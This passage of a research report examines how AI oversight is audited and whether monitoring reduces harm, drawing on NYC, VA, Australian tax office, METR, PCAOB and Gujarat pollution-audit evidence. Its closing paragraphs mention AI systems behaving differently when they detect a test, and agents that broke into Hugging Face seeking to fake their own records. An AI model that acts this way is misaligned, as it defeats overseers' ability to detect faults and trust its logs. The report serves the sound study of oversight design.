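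With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimated total by about ten in either direction. Shared blind spots are a bigger problem, and collecting more data does not remove them. Suppose there are really 100 incidents, and 40 of them are confident, well-written but false answers that neither the reviewers nor the customers recognise as errors. Among the other 60, the two detectors find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, as before. The estimated total is still 60, which implies ten missed incidents, but the true number missed is 50.

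The estimate is also too low in milder cases, where both detectors find the dramatic failures and miss the subtle ones. But if one detector looks only for wrong amounts and the other only for wrong accounts, the estimate will be too high, because they will rarely find the same incident.

The best remedy is to choose detectors that work in different ways. Two AI classifiers built on the same model, or two reviewers with the same training and checklist, will probably miss many of the same things. The bank could instead compare its reviewers' findings with a small random sample of refunds that it traces back to the shop's own records. This takes far longer per case, but it can reveal false answers that look convincing on the screen. The bank can then plant more such cases and see whether its reviewers learn to catch them.

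## What have outside audits of AI oversight found?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of a New York City department that had reviewed 32 companies under the city's law on hiring algorithms. The department had found one violation. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

### How New York City enforces its hiring law

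New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that rely heavily on software to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it picks 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

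The state's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and rechecked the 32 companies, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The possible violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how companies published the results.

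Nobody has ruled on the 17 possible violations, and one company may account for several. But even if half turned out not to be violations, the city would have missed at least seven. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the department's staff judged possible violations, they neither used their formal enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, although both were available.

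The 32 companies were also probably more compliant than most, because they came from lists of employers that had published a bias audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an earlier study that found only 14 published audits among 267 employers. Checking published audits cannot show why the other employers published none. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that it plays too small a part in their decisions to fall under the law. The researchers also suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, since a published audit showing bias could help someone sue.

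The department relied mainly on complaints to find the silent employers, but three quarters of the test calls never reached it. The hotline often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The system also did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring software. Applicants may not even know that software was involved if the employer breaks the rule on notices.

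The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to depend on complaints. Because so few complaints could get through, that lack of evidence means little. The department fully accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and closer work with the technology office. However, it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also refused to fully investigate the possible violations that the auditors had identified, so the true number among the 32 companies may never be known.

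State auditors have also examined how government agencies in New York oversee their own AI. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) reports that state agencies largely regulate themselves. In a 2026 audit, the state criticised New York City for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools, though it may still be incomplete.

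### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. Its inspector general, who has a legal mandate to review the department's programmes, began examining their clinical use in October 2025. In January, before finishing the review, the inspectors warned of a potential risk to patients in a memorandum, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

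The inspectors had access to internal documents, messages and minutes, and interviewed senior officials. VA could not tell them how widely clinicians used the tools, so they looked for indirect evidence. One internal discussion site about VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days. In an application where staff shared prompts, 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

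VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as high-impact, a category that White House rules subject to testing before launch, continuing monitoring and human oversight. It did not class the chat tools that way, although staff used them for much the same job. Officials compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

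VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. But the reporting form had no category for AI, and VA had no way to identify the notes that AI had helped to write. It seems very likely that AI had contributed to some errors. In a study of AI-written clinical notes that the inspectors cite, 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If those rates apply to each sentence and errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has about an 18% chance of containing at least one such invention. VA's own rate could be higher or lower, and clinicians may catch most of the errors.

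The patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025 but had not received a decision. Its AI lead had met only once with the office responsible for digital health. One official told the inspectors that the policy was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", in line with a White House memo's instructions to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. The memo also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, but VA apparently gave that part less weight.

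The January memorandum led VA to add a patient safety representative to its AI assessment subcommittee within months and to begin work on an AI category for error reports. VA accepted two of the three final recommendations outright and the third in principle. Its target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the memorandum. Neither tool could search the web during the review, but VA has since turned on web search for Copilot Chat. The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, and checked its output against the originals.

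### Fourteen approvals and no monitoring

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) looked more closely at individual models when it audited the Australian Taxation Office for parliament. In May 2024 the tax office had 43 AI models of its own in use. The auditors examined all 14 that it had launched since July 2023, along with a group of models that check claims for work expenses. They read emails and other records, met staff, had them demonstrate systems, and took submissions from the public. The audit cost about A$893,000.

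Managers had approved all 14 models before launch, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone regularly monitored any model's performance afterwards. The tax office had set technical performance measures for only one. It said such measures were hard to design for ten others, which look for patterns in data without known answers. The lack of a long-term evaluation is understandable because the models had been running for less than a year, but monitoring should begin on the first day.

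In August 2024, the tax office had no completed assessment under its own data ethics framework for 74% of its models in use, or about 32 models. It also had no central, up-to-date register of models.

Some of the expense models did have performance figures. Officers changed at least one claim in 97.9% or 99.6% of the returns they finished reviewing, depending on which model had selected them. These figures cover only the returns that a model selected, so they do not measure how many false claims the models missed. The tax office had measured a baseline before introducing the models in 2021 but did not include it in its regular reports, so readers could not tell how much the models had improved on the old method.

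The auditors judged the arrangements "partly effective", and the tax office agreed to all seven recommendations. An AI policy due in 2024 had already been delayed to December 2025, and a monitoring system for the whole organisation was due by December 2026. The auditor-general acknowledged that her own office still needed to build the skills to test how AI tools work in practice. The audit therefore provides strong evidence of missing procedures but little evidence of how often the models were wrong.

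### What can outsiders examine at frontier companies?

Most outside reviewers of frontier AI companies depend on an invitation, whereas a national audit office can demand records from a tax office. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most assessments rely on public information and public products. When reviewers do get confidential material, developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of the review and what the reviewers publish.

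The most detailed public reviews come from METR, the non-profit that later investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. In 2025 and 2026, it reviewed risk reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little danger. These reviews were closer to audits of oversight than to model tests, because METR assessed whether Anthropic's reasoning about risk was sound.

| Review | Who decides what to examine | Access | What the public can see |
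| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic writes the reports that METR reviews | Unredacted text, a draft internal review and written answers; interviews with key employees in 2025 | METR's reviews |
| METR's 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI | METR and the companies, by agreement | The models, and confidential information on their abilities, alignment and controls | A general report; those written for each company are private |
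| European Commission, under the AI Act | The Commission | Documents, the model and, if needed, its source code | No duty to publish an evaluation |

Access for the first row has been fairly good. In 2025, METR could read an internal critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) again received an unredacted report. According to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, the report included five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The details of the four-company pilot come from Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on it.

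METR's May 2026 review shows that an invited reviewer can still be critical. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked.

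METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR published both its original review and a version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised people to read the original. This is good practice because a company could otherwise fix the weak points and leave readers thinking its first version had been sound.

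Donations fund METR, and AI companies give it free access to their models. This is better than being paid by the company under review, but METR still depends on companies for invitations and documents, as it did at OpenAI. It could find a flaw in Anthropic's argument, but might not have discovered that an embarrassing test result was missing. The auditors promised under the White House Accord could have the same problem, since each company will hire its own.

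The European Commission can investigate providers of general-purpose AI models without an invitation. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand a provider's documents, which for the most capable models include risk assessments and test results. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But neither article mentions visiting offices or interviewing engineers, and both may be needed to learn whether anyone responds to the alarms.

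### How US regulators inspect company auditors

Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. A listed company chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors. It annually inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and inspects most others at least once every three years.

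According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose which completed audits to examine and which parts of them, and the audit firm has no say. They read the working papers and interview the people who did the audit. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing. The firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to publish it. Criticisms of a firm's general quality controls stay secret if the firm corrects them within 12 months, which gives it a strong reason to act.

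The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures, which the PCAOB published in August.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
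| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The rate for the four largest firms together was 8% in 2025, down from 20% the year before, but the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they selected in 2025.

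PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits inspected. This 5% rate can't be applied to all of Deloitte's audits because, as the board warns, the selection is not a representative sample. Inspectors chose 48 audits because they looked risky, 12 at random, and four to study particular topics. All three deficient audits were among the risky ones. Finding no deficiency in the 12 random audits is reassuring, but the true rate across all of Deloitte's audits could still be as high as 22%.

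An invented example shows how much the choice of audits to inspect can affect the reported deficiency rate. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits. Of these, 100 are risky and 30% of them are deficient, while 4% of the other 900 are. The deficiency rate across all 1,000 is 6.6%. If inspectors choose 48 risky audits and 16 ordinary ones, they should expect to find a rate of about 23%. If they choose 16 risky and 48 ordinary ones the next year, the expected rate falls to about 11%, even though the firm has not improved. Inspectors also read only parts of each audit, so they can miss deficiencies in the rest.

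Deloitte's figures for 2023 to 2025 suggest the difference is real. Inspectors found deficiencies in 21 of the 138 audits they chose for risk (15%) and in three of the other 45 (7%). The numbers are small, and in 2023 the two groups had the same rate.

The sharp fall in 2025 has also made some people suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 14,000, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. Since 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced nearly all the board's members and cut its budget. The article suggests that the board or the commission may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but calls this speculation about a confidential process. EY attributes the fall to a $1 billion investment in technology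 and staff.

The available figures do not show whether auditing improved or inspection became more lenient. Deloitte's mix of risk-based and random selections was almost the same in both years, so it does not explain the fall there. Results at BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, which is evidence against the idea that the board favoured only the largest firms. Either better auditing or more lenient inspection across all firms could explain that pattern. The PCAOB could test this by giving its current inspectors some files from 2023, with the old findings removed, and checking whether they reach the same conclusions.

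### Which faults recur?

The three government audits looked at very different kinds of AI but found several of the same weaknesses.

| Weakness | New York City | Veterans Affairs | Australian tax office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseers do not know what is in use | No active search for employers that publish nothing | No measure of how many clinicians use chat tools | No central register of models |
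| Reports of problems get lost | Hotline sends complaints elsewhere | Error reports have no category for AI | No documented process for finding faults after launch |
| Staff do not use procedures or experts they already have | Workbook and technology office | Patient safety centre | Data ethics assessments |
| Little checking after approval | No routine check that employers repeat the yearly bias audit | No central evaluation of prompts or their output | No regular monitoring of the 14 models |

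US and Dutch auditors also found the first weakness when they checked government registers. The third is perhaps the most encouraging, because using an existing workbook or inviting the patient safety centre to a meeting costs little compared with building a new system.

Like the PCAOB's inspections, these audits can't show what share of organisations have these weaknesses, because audit offices tend to choose organisations where they expect to find something important. ANAO, for instance, picked the tax office because it uses technology extensively. Auditors also work from similar checklists, which makes similar findings more likely.

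Other faults each appeared in only one audit. VA put two tools with similar uses in different risk classes. For two of the 14 Australian models, the tax office did not separate the people who built the model from those who put it into use. Anthropic miscounted a survey answer. Some of these may be common faults that the other auditors did not look for.

That is probably true of the most serious one, in which overseers examine a case and reach the wrong conclusion. Among the government auditors, only New York's found it, but they were also the only ones who repeated the overseers' work case by case. METR did something similar when it went through Anthropic's argument step by step, and also found mistakes.

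## Does continuous oversight reduce harm, and what does it cost?

Auditors have found many gaps in AI oversight, but they have not measured how much harm closing them would prevent. Comparing incident counts before and after oversight improves can mislead, because better oversight also uncovers incidents that were already happening. Once VA adds an AI category to its error reports, for example, the count in that category can only rise from zero, even if the chat tools become safer.

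### Why incident counts mislead

In China, for example, the government suspected local officials of tampering with air pollution readings and switched cities to automatic monitors on different dates. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* compares readings just before and just after each switch, and finds that reported levels of PM10 (fine dust and soot) immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Pollution is very unlikely to have risen that much overnight in one city after another, so the earlier readings were probably too low.

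Injury records have the same problem. In the late 1980s, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled, according to the economist David Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress on safety inspections. Conversely, an inspected workplace may report fewer injuries in the hope of avoiding another visit, as Johnson, Levine and Toffel warn in the appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023).

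Even an accurate count of harms can give a misleading picture of whether oversight works. Inspectors often arrive after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without an inspection. Levine also criticised OSHA for pointing to the low injury rates of companies in its voluntary safety programme, because a company needs a below-average rate to join. A comparison between AI companies that invite auditors and those that don't would have a similar flaw. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) bases a proposal for AI governance on publicly reported harms, and acknowledges that this record also has selection and reporting biases.

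A fair test of whether oversight reduces harm needs a comparison group, preferably chosen at random, and a measure of harm that works the same way in both groups. Researchers have run such tests in factories and other workplaces.

### Auditors who no longer depended on their clients

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on about half of 473 plants for two years:

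- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Other plants paid 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

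Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while back-checks put the figure at 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. The improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors, because auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one.

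About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants with the new arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of this modest drop came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to roughly a tenth of the plants.

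The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. The package did not end false reporting, since 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks. The regulator later adopted random assignment and fixed fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

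### Live data with and without a price

Two later experiments in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, resemble continuous monitoring of AI more closely. Both used devices that continuously measure the particulates in a factory's chimney. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) tested what happened when the regulator received the data. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) then tested a market in which plants needed a permit for every kilogram they emitted.

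| | Live data alone | Live data plus a market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants assigned | 141 to send live data; 139 to a comparison group | 162 to the market; 156 to the existing rules, also with monitors |
| Consequence of high emissions | Warnings; penalties only after an inspector took a sample | The cost of permits, and a fine for every kilogram without one |
| Effect on emissions | No detectable difference | 20% to 30% lower |

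The first experiment had an escalation procedure. Each week the regulator texted and emailed the five worst plants above the limit. A plant that stayed among the worst got a letter, then a meeting, and after four weeks a visit. But a plant over the limit heard nothing if five others were worse, and the regulator could not use the live data to punish anyone.

Average pollution across the sample fell 45% between the first survey and the last, from 338 to 185 milligrams per cubic metre. Plants that sent no data improved about as much as those that did. Without this comparison group, the whole improvement might have been attributed to the monitors.

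Live data may still have had an effect despite this result. About 40% of the comparison plants had also installed monitors, although these sent nothing to the regulator, and visits had started only a few months before the final survey. The estimates were also imprecise: one is compatible with a change between a 41% cut and a 20% rise, and another, which gives less weight to extreme readings, with a change between a 14% cut and a 28% rise.

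In the second experiment, each plant paid a deposit from which the regulator deducted fines. The fine per kilogram was twice the highest price a permit could reach. When a monitor sent no data, the regulator filled the gap with an estimate that became more punitive as more data went missing. The regulator fined a couple of plants after the first period, and nearly all of them took the rules seriously from then on. Plants held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% had met the old standard before the market began.

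The market also reduced the cost of achieving a given level of emissions by an estimated 11%, because plants that could cut emissions cheaply made more of the cuts. The researchers estimate that the value of the lives saved was at least 25 times the cost. However, the fines were not solely responsible for these benefits. The market also let plants trade, regulated total emissions instead of the concentration at one moment, and turned out to have a stricter limit than the old rules. It could not have worked without the monitors, so live data seems to have been necessary but not sufficient.

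The monitors also needed checking. In 2017 the regulator noticed that when plants arranged their own monitors' calibration, the readings were consistently lower than earlier manual inspections had suggested. After independent calibration, the monitors recorded much higher emissions.

### Workplace inspections by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not chosen. The study used insurance claims instead of employers' own injury logs to avoid the record-keeping problem. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the benefit seemed to last at least five years. The study found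 no sign of lower employment, sales or business survival.

A review by the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence only "moderate", although Levine compared the study to a clinical trial. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they matched comparison workplaces by industry, region and size. Levine's estimate that each inspection saved employers and insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years is also uncertain. Only about $33,000 of that is direct savings on claims, and the rest depends on a survey of executives about indirect costs.

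A larger study used a real lottery to select workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes early results for 13,251 workplaces on OSHA's federal inspection lists. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The version that Johnson and colleagues published in 2023 estimates that an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers handled workplaces that weren't chosen, since about a quarter of them were inspected within three years anyway.

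An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. The agency spent roughly $1,400 to $4,300 for each serious injury it prevented, depending on the estimate, not counting what employers spent on repairs. It could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. This is encouraging for AI, because an overseer may know which systems are riskiest but not which would benefit most from a review.

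### Is there a comparable trial of AI oversight?

There appears to be no comparable trial of AI oversight, one that randomly assigns organisations or AI systems to stricter oversight and then measures harm. Researchers run many randomised trials involving AI, but usually to answer a different question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), for instance, defines such a trial as one that measures the effect of using AI or having access to it.

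A government could run such a trial by introducing back-checks to its departments in random order, as the Surat researchers did with monitors. An independent team would have to measure harm the same way in every department, including those still waiting for back-checks. The trial would need many systems, because serious incidents are rare. If 5% of systems normally cause one each year and oversight halves that, the trial would need about 900 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could be smaller if it measured something more common, such as wrong decisions.

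The lack of a trial limits what can be claimed about the benefits, but it is a weak reason to postpone monitoring. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that delaying transparency and accountability rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive. Gujarat's regulator, for example, could not have learned how much the state's plants polluted by waiting for better reports from the same auditors. This argument is strongest for cheap measures that produce information, and weaker for rules that keep a useful system off the market.

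### What does oversight cost?

Organisations publish little about what they spend on AI oversight. The public figures are for single reviews, which cost far more than routine monitoring. For example, the audit of the Australian tax office cost about A$893,000, and METR's investigation used about $400,000 in model access.

If staff time costs $50 an hour and each recheck takes six minutes, rechecking 250 of the bank agent's refunds a month costs $15,000 a year, and rechecking 1,000 costs $60,000. With the larger sample and the stricter threshold described earlier, the bank would also restrict a good agent about once a year instead of once in six years. If each restriction lasts a month, it costs about $25,000 in extra approvals. Together, the extra rechecks and restrictions would cost about $65,000 a year. The bank would notice a doubling of the error rate after about one month instead of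 nearly four, which would save about $67,000 in wrong refunds each time. The bank would therefore break even if the error rate doubled about once a year.

Computing costs depend mostly on how much the bank checks automatically. If a second model of the same price rereads everything, the computing bill could nearly double, but rereading a random 5% would add at most about 5%. Storing logs adds less to the bill, but it also creates privacy risks.

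Delaying the launch can cost more than either. If the agent saves 2,000 hours of staff work a month, each additional month of review before launch costs the bank up to $100,000, more than a year of the extra checks would cost. This favours a shorter review followed by close monitoring, if the bank can reverse the agent's early mistakes. A longer review may be worth the money for a system whose errors are irreversible.

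Oversight adds the most work per case for small deployers. The number of checks needed to detect a given error rate hardly depends on how many cases a system handles, unless the sample is a large share of them. For the bank, 250 checks a month add about 4.5 seconds of work per refund. For a shop with 500 refunds a month, the same 250 checks add three minutes per refund, half the time the agent was supposed to save.

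Small firms could share the work. If ten shops use the same agent, each can recheck 25 refunds and send the results to the supplier. The combined results would reveal a fault in the shared model but probably not a mistake in one shop's settings. Regulators can also exempt systems that could do little harm. Gujarat exempts certain dye plants from its audits if they produce less than 25,000 litres of wastewater a day. Potential harm is a better test than the number of employees, because a company with five staff can sell software that screens thousands of tenants.

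### Can auditing become a ritual?

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, makes the best-known argument against spending more on audits. Power argued that as auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. Organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted. Audits could become a ritual that reassured people without giving them much control, and when something went wrong, the usual response was to demand more audits.

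Gujarat's old system fits this description well. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably took no measurements. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator barely read them for that reason. The industry asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow them up. Even so, the system had been running for 13 years when the trial began.

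AI audits could easily go the same way. The White House Accord, for example, lets each company hire its own auditor and decide what its controls are supposed to do. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that AI companies, like companies in other fields, have strong incentives to game audits and influence what gets reported.

The best reply to Power also comes from Gujarat. When the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and had their work back-checked, the same people using the same instruments reported much more accurately, and pollution fell. Auditing was a ritual there because of its incentives, which the state could change. The back-checkers measured the smoke and wastewater themselves instead of reviewing the auditors' paperwork. This matters because Power could object that back-checks are just another layer of auditing, which somebody will eventually have to audit. An AI audit can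 avoid becoming a ritual in the same way if somebody regularly checks a sample of decisions against what really happened.

### What would carry over to AI?

| Feature of the trials | Use for AI |
| --- | --- |
| An outside body chooses and pays the auditor | Practical for hiring tools or credit models, with a levy on companies; harder for frontier models, which few independent auditors can assess |
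| Back-checks | Easy where a decision has a checkable answer; difficult where experts disagree about the right one |
| Missing data count against the operator | Easy to copy for missing logs or skipped checks |
| Automatic fines | Suitable for clear failures, such as a late incident report; risky where the measure is easy to game |
| One accepted measure of harm | Mostly absent, since a kilogram of dust has no equivalent for bad advice |
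| Hundreds of similar sites | Available among hospitals, banks and employers, but not among a handful of frontier companies |
| A regulator that already punishes violations | Varies by country and industry |

The last row may matter most. Plants in Gujarat had reason to believe that a bad report would hurt them, and those in Surat knew the regulator would deduct fines from their deposits. If an AI company faces no consequence for a bad audit, a more honest auditor may make the report more accurate without changing the company's behaviour.

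AI is easier to observe than a factory in some respects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems produce extensive logs, and that operators can watch agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human workers. An auditor can also test a saved copy of a model on the same case a thousand times. Correcting a fault in a widely used model can protect every customer at once, whereas repairing a broken guard rail protects one factory.

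A plant manager could run the filters harder on the day of a scheduled visit, which is one reason to make back-checks unannounced. With AI, the system itself may also behave differently when it detects a test, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had looked for ways to fake their own records. An AI back-check therefore needs test cases that look like ordinary work, and evidence from outside the system's own logs.
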